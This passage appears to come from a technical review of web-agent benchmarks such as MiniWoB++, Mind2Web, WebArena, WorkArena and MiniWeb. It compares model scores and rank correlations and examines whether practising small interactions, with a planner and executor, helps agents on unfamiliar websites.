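Synapse removes irrelevant parts of each page and shows the language model complete recordings of successful episodes. It stores these recordings and retrieves the ones that best match the new task. With GPT-3.5, it averaged a 99.2% success rate on 64 MiniWoB++ tasks, with 50 episodes per task. It had no recordings of 16 of these tasks and still succeeded on them almost every time.

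Synapse completed almost no tasks on Mind2Web. The table gives its results, in percent, grouped by how much the test tasks differed from the recordings in its memory.

| Mind2Web test | Correct steps | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar websites | 30.6 | 2.4 |
| Unfamiliar websites | 24.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar areas of the web | 26.4 | 1.5 |

An agent could thus score 99.2% on MiniWoB++ and still fail nearly every task on realistic pages. Besides the pages, the two tests differed in their grading, since Mind2Web's can reject valid alternative routes, and in the version of GPT-3.5 the researchers used.

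The way Synapse shortened the pages matters more. On Mind2Web, a separate model picked the five elements it rated most relevant, and these included the correct element only 53% of the time. Synapse therefore couldn't get much more than half of the steps right, however well GPT-3.5 chose among them. If the separate model's errors were independent across steps, an agent that always chose the correct element when it was included would complete only about 1% of seven-step tasks (0.53⁷ ≈ 0.012).

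A filter that kept more elements didn't solve the problem. MindAct, the agent Deng and colleagues built for Mind2Web, kept 50 elements, which included the right one 86% of the time. With GPT-3.5, it got only 17.4% of the steps right on familiar websites. GPT-3.5 evidently had trouble choosing among many elements, a difficulty that hardly arises on a MiniWoB page.

Synapse's MiniWoB++ prompts were also carefully fitted to the tasks. Furuta and colleagues describe how, for the calendar task, Synapse turns a request for a date in May into the instruction to click "Prev" seven times, because the calendar starts in December. Such preparation is possible for 64 known tasks but not for the whole web. Synapse's memory also helped less on Mind2Web. A new email task on MiniWoB++ closely resembles one already in the memory, but on Mind2Web tasks from unfamiliar areas of the web, the memory raised the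 share of correct steps by only 0.2 points.

### Six models in the same software

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues varied the software much less. They ran six language models in GenericAgent, an agent that works across all of BrowserGym's benchmarks. In the tests below, the models received text descriptions of the pages but no screenshots.

The table gives their success rates in percent, with each model's rank in brackets. The first level of WorkArena consists of single operations on an office platform, such as ordering a laptop or sorting a list. The second level combines several operations.

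| Model | MiniWoB (625 episodes) | WebArena (812) | WorkArena level 1 (330) | WorkArena level 2 (235) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8 (1) | 36.2 (1) | 56.4 (2) | 39.1 (1) |
| o1-mini | 67.8 (2) | 28.6 (3) | 56.7 (1) | 14.9 (2) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.6 (3) | 24.0 (4) | 43.3 (4) | 7.2 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 63.8 (4) | 31.4 (2) | 45.5 (3) | 8.5 (3) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.6 (5) | 18.4 (5) | 27.9 (5) | 2.1 (5) |
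| GPT-4o mini | 56.6 (6) | 17.4 (6) | 27.0 (6) | 1.3 (6) |

An agent's MiniWoB score doesn't show how often it will succeed on a realistic site. GPT-4o mini completed 57% of MiniWoB episodes but only 17% of WebArena tasks and 1% of the second level of WorkArena. Claude led o1-mini by two points on MiniWoB, within the margin of error, but by 24 points on WorkArena's second level. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues suggest that Claude may have benefited from specific training in using computers.

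Correcting for task length doesn't make MiniWoB results much better at predicting WorkArena results. Claude succeeded in about 70% of MiniWoB episodes, taking 3.7 steps on average. If every step had the same chance of going right, that chance would be about 0.91, since 0.91^3.7 ≈ 0.70. On the second level of WorkArena, where Claude took 33.8 steps on average, the same chance per step would give a success rate of about 4%, but Claude reached 39%.

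HTML-T5++ did worse on joined tasks than independent errors would predict, while Claude did far better than they would predict on long tasks. This may be partly because Claude's MiniWoB failures weren't spread evenly over its steps. Some MiniWoB tasks, such as those that require dragging, seem to be nearly impossible in this software. Agents can also often notice and correct a slip in an office task. The success rate on small tasks is therefore a poor basis for estimating the success rate on larger ones.

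### Ranking the models

The MiniWoB scores are much better at putting the six models in order. *Spearman's rank correlation* measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Between MiniWoB and WebArena, o1-mini and Llama 405B each drop one place and GPT-4o rises two. The other three stay where they are. The squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, which gives

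ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.83

The same calculation gives 0.89 for the first level of WorkArena and 0.94 for the second. With only six models, a random ranking would match WebArena's ranking at least this closely about 3% of the time, so the agreement is unlikely to be pure luck.

The correlations are imprecise. Llama 405B and GPT-4o scored less than a point apart on MiniWoB, and each score has a standard error of about two points. If GPT-4o had scored higher than Llama 405B, the correlation with WebArena would have been 0.94 instead of 0.83.

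MiniWoB's ranking also agrees less well with that of WebLINX, which, like Mind2Web, compares single actions with recordings of people using websites. The correlation was only about 0.55, and Llama 405B fell from third place to last. The lower correlation may be due as much to WebLINX's grading as to its websites.

Lù and Reddy provide results for more models in the same agent software. They list the six models above alongside Gemini 3.1 Pro and three versions of Qwen3.5. Over these ten models, the rank correlation of MiniWoB is 0.88 with WebArena, 0.95 with the first level of WorkArena and 0.96 with the second. (These comparisons use the 381 WebArena tasks reserved for testing, and some models attempted only 147 of the 185 test tasks from WorkArena's second level.)

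### Models with similar MiniWoB scores

Correlations this high are easier to get when the models differ widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly better than GPT-4o mini even without a benchmark, so it is more useful to know whether MiniWoB can separate models that are all fairly good.

The next table lists the eight models that scored at least 69% on MiniWoB among the GenericAgent results that Lù and Reddy report. They took the scores of GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet from the BrowserGym leaderboard, and they trained the small model A3-Qwen3.5-9B themselves. All scores are success rates in percent.

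| Model | MiniWoB | WebArena | WorkArena level 1 | WorkArena level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1 | 53.8 | 79.4 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.7 | 51.2 | 79.7 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.1 | 42.3 | 58.5 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5 | not given | 79.1 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.9 | 41.5 | 57.0 | 18.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.7 | not given | 63.3 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8 | 36.0 | 56.4 | 38.8 |
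| A3-Qwen3.5-9B | 69.0 | 41.5 | 51.5 | 9.7 |

The last five models in the table are within 2.5 points of one another on MiniWoB, but their scores on WorkArena's second level range from 9.7% to 69.4%. GPT-5 scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on MiniWoB but completed more than three times as many of these office tasks.

For these eight models, the squared rank differences between MiniWoB and the second level of WorkArena add up to 44:

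ρ = 1 − (6 × 44) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.48

With eight models, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance. The correlation with the first level of WorkArena is still 0.86. MiniWoB therefore seems to rank strong models reasonably well for single office operations, but is of little use for predicting which will do best on longer combinations of operations.

GPT-5's score calls for some caution. The second level of WorkArena has 57 dashboard tasks among its 185 test tasks, and every model that Lù and Reddy ran themselves failed all 57. A model that fails them all can score at most 69.2%, slightly less than GPT-5's result, so GPT-5 either completed some of the dashboard tasks or was run on a different selection of tasks. Without GPT-5, the correlation is 0.54, so the weak agreement doesn't depend on this one score.

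On the first level of WorkArena, Gemini 3 Pro is 21 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. About two-thirds of this lead comes from the 60 tasks that involve sorting a list, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.3% and Flash Lite 10.0%. The two models are within ten points of each other in every category of MiniWoB, so the MiniWoB scores did not reveal Flash Lite's problem with sorting.

On the second level, most of the gap between Qwen3.5-27B and A3-Qwen3.5-9B comes from 26 impossible tasks, which the agent should report as impossible. The larger model got half of these right and the smaller one got none. MiniWoB has no category for recognising impossible requests, although this ability matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on an assistant.

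### One model before and after training

A3-Qwen3.5-9B also allows a cleaner comparison, because Lù and Reddy tested the same model before and after further training. They had Gemini 3 Pro create and attempt 3,000 tasks on WebArena's sites. A language model judged the results, and Lù and Reddy then trained the small model on the 2,322 attempts that passed.

Its success rate rose on all the benchmarks, but by very different amounts:

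| Benchmark | Tasks or episodes | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 381 | 31.0 | 41.5 | 10.5 |
| WorkArena level 1 | 330 | 33.3 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| WorkArena level 2 | 185 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| MiniWoB | 625 | 63.2 | 69.0 | 5.8 |

The training helped with some of the basic skills that MiniWoB tests. In one MiniWoB episode, the original model spent ten actions clicking on a time field without entering the time correctly. The trained model typed "03:42 AM" and submitted the form in three actions.

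But the size of the gain on MiniWoB gave little indication of the gain elsewhere. The 9B model gained 5.8 points on MiniWoB and 18.2 on WorkArena's first level. The 2B version of Qwen rose from 11.8% to 38.6% on MiniWoB, but it gained only 2.5 points on WorkArena's first level and remained at zero on the second. Perhaps the 2B model had learned to use individual controls but couldn't keep track of a longer task.

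The model had trained on the same websites that WebArena uses, though with different tasks, so its WebArena result does not show how well it handles unfamiliar sites. This may be why it equalled the much larger Qwen3.5-27B on WebArena but did worse on WorkArena. A high score on a realistic benchmark can also overstate how well an agent will do elsewhere.

### Remaining differences between the benchmarks

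Test conditions differ between benchmarks even when the model and software are the same. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues set higher step limits for the longer benchmarks, up to 50 for the second level of WorkArena. Claude's episodes there were long, so even this limit may have cut off some attempts that were still making progress. The benchmarks also use different grading methods, so grading errors are likely to affect their scores differently.

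Faulty or nearly impossible tasks lower models' scores more than they change the ranking. If no model can do the 57 dashboard tasks, every model's score falls by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. The same may be true of MiniWoB's dragging tasks. This is one reason a benchmark can rank models correctly and still give a misleading idea of how often they succeed.

The benchmarks may also be in the models' training data. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why GPT-4o scored 31.4% on WebArena when an earlier version had scored 23.5% with a similar agent. They also suggest that the newer version may reason better, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If models have seen MiniWoB's pages too, their scores on it are inflated, and part of the drop from MiniWoB to newer benchmarks comes from that inflation, not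 from harder tasks. The inflation could also differ between models and so affect their ranking.

Using the same agent software on every benchmark doesn't make it equally suited to each. With GenericAgent, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on all of MiniWoB, lower than the much weaker GPT-3.5 scored on 64 tasks with Synapse's tailored prompts. On WebArena, the best GenericAgent result that Lù and Reddy report is 53.8%, while OpAgent, a specialised system of several cooperating agents, reached 71.6%. The gap between small and realistic tasks therefore depends partly on how much work people have put into the agent's software for each.

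## Training on small interactions and testing on unfamiliar websites

Comparing scores shows whether agents that do well on small tasks also do well on large ones, but not whether practising the small tasks would make an agent better at the large ones. A more capable model tends to do well on both, even without practising either.

To find out whether training on small interactions helps an agent use unfamiliar websites, researchers have to train an agent on those interactions, test it on websites it did not train on, and compare the results with the same agent's results before the training. They should also give another copy of the agent an equal amount of different training, such as recordings of complete tasks, because almost any practice in a browser might help a small model a little. Without this comparison, they could credit the small interactions with an improvement that other training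 would also have produced. The Alaska Airlines experiments could not answer the question because Liu and colleagues trained a new agent on the airline's own form.

### Training language models on MiniWoB

Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, trained small open models on MiniWoB++ and, separately, on single office operations from WorkArena. Each small model first learned to imitate a larger model's successful attempts at the tasks, then trained further with reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on new episodes of the tasks it had practised and on tasks left out of its training. The table gives success rates in percent.

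| Llama 3.1 8B | MiniWoB++, practised tasks | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, practised tasks | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5 | 43.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| Cloning only | 55.2 | 56.7 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 67.2 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| The larger model (Llama 3.3 70B) | 63.2 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 44.0 |

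The full training raised the score on new MiniWoB++ tasks by 27 points, so much of what the model learned carried over. But many of the new tasks were close relatives of the practised ones. The model practised ticking boxes described by synonyms, for example, and then faced boxes that the instruction named directly. It practised the medium and hard versions of a task with tabs, and the test included the easy version. (The paper's main text speaks of 30 MiniWoB++ tasks, while its appendix lists 99 for training and 23 for testing.)

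Vattikonda and colleagues did not test whether the model trained on MiniWoB++ did any better on WorkArena, but their results give some reason to think it might. Reinforcement learning alone did not improve performance on the practised WorkArena tasks, and 14 of the 33 tasks remained completely unsolved even after cloning. The researchers attribute this partly to missing basic skills, because a model that can't operate a filter never earns the reward for using one. Practice on small pages could teach such skills.

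Other studies train models elsewhere and test them on MiniWoB. *WebWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates web pages. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 8,000 simulated episodes improved its results by 9.9% on MiniWoB++ and 10.9% on WebArena. *Explorer* (2025) reports that a model with about four billion parameters, trained on automatically generated recordings from the web, beat GPT-4 on MiniWoB++ without training on it. Lù and Reddy also used MiniWoB as an unfamiliar test for a model trained on WebArena's sites. Broad training on the web evidently helps with small interactions, but these results are not evidence that training on small interactions helps elsewhere.

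*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) comes closer, since its agent practised on synthetic websites. The paper's full method, which uses verified sites, outperformed reinforcement learning on unverified ones by 16.5 points on MiniWoB++, 14.2 on WebShop and 6.2 on a set of WebArena-compatible tasks. The gain was smallest on the tasks that least resembled the training sites, so some of the benefit was probably specific to that kind of page. The full method also seems to give rewards before the end of an episode, so verification may not explain the whole difference.

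### LifeMem: carrying experience from MiniWoB++ to Mind2Web

An agent can also reuse experience without training the model. Qiu and colleagues' LifeMem system stores recordings of past episodes and groups them by shared steps. A language model then writes a short general lesson for each group. For each new task, the agent's prompt includes a few similar recordings from the same environment and the lessons for their groups.

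An agent using LifeMem, a memory system, went through ten environments in order, ending with MiniWoB++ and then Mind2Web. The researchers call this pair a natural curriculum because Mind2Web has more complex pages. LifeMem raised GPT-4o-mini's average score on the two from 14.7 without a memory to 41.2. Qwen3-32B's score hardly changed (32.0 to 32.6), and DeepSeek-V3.2's, which was the highest without a memory, fell from 48.1 to 34.1.

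Even the large gain for GPT-4o-mini isn't evidence of transfer from MiniWoB++ to real web pages, because by the final test the memory also contained recordings from Mind2Web, which the agent could have used. The published results do show the reverse effect, where adding Mind2Web's recordings raised the models' MiniWoB++ scores by 2.8%, 3.3% and 16.0% of their earlier values. MiniWoB++ had only 48 test tasks, so the two smaller gains are each about what one extra success would produce.

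Qiu and colleagues tested transfer to environments the agent had no recordings of, though these were not websites. In one test, an agent with experience of customer service for a shop had to handle customer service for an airline. Its success rate rose from 32% to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and from 38% to 44% with DeepSeek, a gain of three cases out of 50 for each model. GPT-4o-mini did just as well when it received only the written lessons. This is a promising sign that general advice can carry over, though a gain of three cases could easily be luck.

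### MiniWeb: websites built around single interactions

In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much closer to the one described at the start. They built MiniWeb, a collection of 65 synthetic websites, and had a model practise one short interaction at a time on some of them, rather than on MiniWoB's own pages.

MiniWeb includes a shop, a bank, a map service, a patient portal and a dating site, most of them modelled on well-known real sites. The sites share a fictional city and can affect one another. For example, a purchase in the shop produces a receipt in the email site. A coding agent wrote the software from the annotators' specifications, and people reviewed every site. The server logs each request and keeps each session's changes separate, so many agents can work at once from the same starting state, as on MiniWoB, even though these sites have many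 pages and store data.

The researchers chose 37 interactions and grouped them into seven families: navigation, text entry, selection, forms, dragging and gestures, reasoning, and what they call out-of-page input and output, such as uploading or exporting a file. Six annotators then wrote 369 tasks that combine these interactions, and 43 of the tasks span several sites.

In one MiniWeb task, the agent has to search the map for coffee, set the minimum rating to four stars and open a particular café. Fara1.5-4B, a small model trained to operate computers, opened the right café but didn't set the rating filter. An ordinary benchmark would record only a failure. MiniWeb grades the search, the filter and the navigation separately as passed or failed, and counts the task as a success only if the agent passes every required part.

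If an agent's errors are independent and its success rate on tasks with one interaction is *p*, its expected success rate on tasks with *n* interactions is *pⁿ*. The agents' results were close to this prediction. For ten open-weight agents with four to nine billion parameters, *p* averaged 62%, which predicts 38% for two interactions and 24% for three. Their actual averages were within 3.8 percentage points of the prediction at every length. The best fine-tuned agent's results on the joined MiniWoB tasks did not follow this pattern.

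Agents with similar overall scores often had different weaknesses. Qwen3.5-9B completed 54.7% of the tasks and Fara1.5-4B 53.1%, but Qwen was better at selection and Fara at navigation. Anyone improving either model would need to know this, and the overall scores don't show it.

### Dragging

All ten agents did worst on dragging and gestures. They succeeded in 12.4% of these interactions on average, and none passed more than 24%. The next-weakest family of interactions, out-of-page input and output, had an average success rate of 38.0%.

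These figures rest on only 17 interactions per agent, 11 with sliders and six that require drawing a signature. The ten agents together succeeded about 21 times in 170 attempts. That is enough to show that they were bad at these two controls, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of dragging, such as rearranging a list. One agent, Fara-7B, had no drag action, so it could only score zero.

In 72% of the failures, the agent had reached the right slider or canvas but went wrong during the gesture or just after it. Pham-Dinh and colleagues explain that an agent usually plans a drag from a single screenshot and sees the resulting value only when it lets go. A small error in position sets the wrong price limit, which the agent has to notice before trying again.

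They also suggest that agents haven't learned to drag because recordings of complete tasks rarely include it. To choose their interactions, they had Claude Opus 4.8 label 15,727 tasks from WebArena, WebShop, WebVoyager (a benchmark on live websites) and Mind2Web. Only 0.3% of the 52,207 labels involved dragging, while dragging accounts for about 9% of the MiniWoB episodes that Lù and Reddy ran.

The 0.3% is a rough estimate. More than three-quarters of the labelled tasks come from WebShop, where the agent acts only by searching and choosing buttons. Without WebShop, the share could be as high as 1.7%, which is still low. The labels also describe what the user wants rather than how the controls work. No label mentions dragging, and the 0.3% consists entirely of price filters, which may or may not be sliders. Labelling the physical actions people took on these sites might give a different number.

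Even so, the main point seems right. An agent could do well on all four benchmarks without being able to drag anything. MiniWoB's toy pages test dragging directly, which the more realistic benchmarks mostly don't.

The specialised web agents did 9% to 18% worse at dragging than the general-purpose models. The researchers take this as a sign that training on complete tasks neglects rare interactions. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance.

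### Practising one interaction at a time

For training, Pham-Dinh and colleagues set aside 13 of the 65 sites and generated practice episodes on the other 52. Each episode covers a single interaction, such as filtering a list by date. Their program, MiniWebGen, works as follows:

1. A language model summarises human demonstrations of the interaction into a general guide.
2. The program picks a site, a control on it and a value to set.
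3. The language model writes an instruction, and then a script that carries it out with mouse and keyboard actions. It can read the page's DOM to find the control.
4. The program keeps the episode only if the site's own records show that the intended change had not happened before and has happened now.

The last step lets code determine the reward on these sites, as it does on MiniWoB's pages, so nobody has to judge the result. The program produced 3,128 usable episodes at about four cents each. The researchers added versions in which the agent makes a mistake and corrects it, which addresses a weakness of the flawless demonstrations used in 2017. They also joined some episodes in pairs. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on all of these episodes by behavioural cloning, which took 22 hours of processor time.

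On 103 single interactions from the 13 unseen sites, the model's success rate rose from 55.3% to 80.3%. The model improved in every family of interactions it had practised. Practice on small interactions therefore carried over to unseen sites, at least for the same kinds of interaction.

Despite this, success on 62 complete tasks from the unseen sites barely changed, going from 38.7% to 39.2%. The *pⁿ* rule implies a much larger gain. A model that gets 55.3% of interactions right should complete about 17% of tasks with three of them (0.553³), and one that gets 80.3% right should complete about 52%. On three outside benchmarks, the trained model did significantly worse than before training.

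One reason is that the model stopped too soon. It had learned from very short episodes, and its median attempt on WebVoyager shrank from 80 steps to nine. The researchers tested this explanation by training another copy without the final step of each episode, in which the agent signals that it is done. This copy no longer stopped early but completed only 34.4% of the tasks. The model had learned to carry out a single clear instruction, but apparently not to break a longer request into a series of them.

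### Adding a planner

The researchers therefore split the work between two copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a combination they call MiniWebAgent. An untrained copy, the planner, looks at the page and issues one instruction at a time, such as "set the minimum rating to four stars." The trained copy, the executor, carries out the instruction in at most 15 actions and reports back.

They tested it on the unseen MiniWeb sites and on three outside benchmarks. WebArena-Lite is a smaller version of WebArena. WebVoyager uses 15 live websites, and Online-Mind2Web uses 136. The table gives success rates in percent. "Complete tasks" and "short interactions" refer to the recordings used to train the executor.

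| Agent | Unseen MiniWeb sites (62 tasks) | WebArena-Lite (154) | WebVoyager (536) | Online-Mind2Web (280) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, untrained | 38.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 | 17.9 |
| One model, short interactions | 39.2 | 20.3 | 32.8 | 8.6 |
| Planner, untrained executor | 45.2 | 30.7 | 59.9 | 21.8 |
| Planner, complete tasks | 47.8 | 34.2 | 62.1 | 23.2 |
| Planner, short interactions | 58.1 | 36.4 | 65.5 | 33.9 |

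MiniWebAgent scored higher than the single untrained model by 19.4 points on the unseen MiniWeb sites, 9.3 on WebArena-Lite, 20.0 on WebVoyager and 16.1 on Online-Mind2Web. Adding the planner without any training accounted for 14.4 of the 20.0 points on WebVoyager, and for between a quarter and two-fifths of the gain on each of the other three.

Of the two agents with planners, the one whose executor was trained on short interactions scored higher than the one whose executor was untrained, by 12.9 points on the unseen MiniWeb sites, 5.6 on WebArena-Lite, 5.6 on WebVoyager and 12.1 on Online-Mind2Web. All four differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. This is the most direct evidence so far that practice on small interactions can improve an agent's performance on unfamiliar websites, but it applies only to agents that can break a task into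 those interactions.

The agent with the planner also needs more computation. On WebArena-Lite, it called the model about 58 times per task, compared with 29 for the single untrained model. The extra calls can't explain the effect of practice, because the planner with the untrained executor made just as many.

On tasks that consist of a single interaction, adding the planner lowered the trained model's score from 80.3% to 71.5%, presumably because there was nothing to plan and the extra instructions gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

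The researchers also tried a separate specialist for each group of skills, so the planner could send a slider to one and a form to another. The specialists did no better overall than the single executor trained on everything, and they did significantly worse on Online-Mind2Web. This fits DeepMind's earlier result with joint training on MiniWoB.

### Short interactions or complete tasks?

For comparison, the researchers collected recordings of complete tasks on the same 52 sites and trained another executor on almost exactly the same number of steps, about 27,600. With the planner, this executor did slightly better than the untrained one on all four tests, but none of the differences was significant.

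The executor trained on short interactions scored higher on all four benchmarks, but its lead was clear only on Online-Mind2Web, at 10.7 points. Its 10.2-point lead on the unseen MiniWeb sites was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and its leads on the other two benchmarks were small. Pham-Dinh and colleagues cautiously conclude that data on single skills is "at least as useful" as data on complete tasks at this size.

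Even this may be too favourable to the short interactions, because the two sets of recordings differ in more than length:

- The recordings of complete tasks came from the untrained Qwen3.5-4B, so the executor learned from its own successes. Gemini 3.5 Flash, with access to the DOM, produced the actions in the short episodes.
- A language model decided which complete tasks had succeeded. In a check on human-written tasks, about 22% of the episodes it accepted were failures according to the task verifiers. The short episodes had to pass an exact check.
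- Both executors worked under a planner that gives short instructions. This is what one had practised, whereas the other had learned to handle whole requests.

The researchers don't report how a single model performs without a planner after training on complete tasks. Most web agents are trained this way, so it would be the more natural comparison. Until someone runs this test with equally good recordings, it will be hard to say how much of the advantage comes from practising small interactions and how much from better examples.

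### How unfamiliar the websites were

The 13 unseen MiniWeb sites came from the same project as the 52 training sites and share their fictional city, code style and list of interactions. Live websites are a harder test, so the 12.1 points on Online-Mind2Web are the most convincing result.

The outside benchmarks were not entirely independent of the training either. The researchers used tasks from WebArena, WebVoyager and Mind2Web to decide which interactions to include, so the practice was partly tailored to those benchmarks. Two of the training sites also reuse data from WebArena's forum and its copy of GitLab. Without the tasks on those two sites, practice added 4.8 points on WebArena-Lite instead of 5.6, and the gain was no longer significant.

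On the live websites, the researchers ran each agent only once. They left out 107 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks and 20 of the 300 in Online-Mind2Web, mostly because the tasks were impossible or the sites blocked their browser. These exclusions apply to every agent in the table, so the scores can be compared fairly with each other, but not with those that other papers report for the full benchmarks.

Language models graded the live results. On MiniWeb, people checked 120 episodes, and the automatic verifiers agreed with them on about 89% of outcomes. Two people agreed with each other on 93%, so the verifiers were not much worse than a second human checker. The verifiers' mistakes would distort the measured effect of practice only if they favoured one agent over another.

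The study also doesn't show that practice solved the dragging problem. In the training data, 73 of the 74 slider episodes involved clicking the slider's track to set the value instead of dragging the handle. The model did practice drawing signatures, but with sliders it mostly learned to click instead of drag, which will fail on sites whose sliders don't respond to clicks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fixed this weakness.

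Finally, all the training results come from one model with four billion parameters, and the researchers tested neither larger models nor more practice. A model that already operates most controls reliably has less to gain from practising them. For such a model, the same money might be better spent on long tasks, or on the few interactions it still gets wrong.
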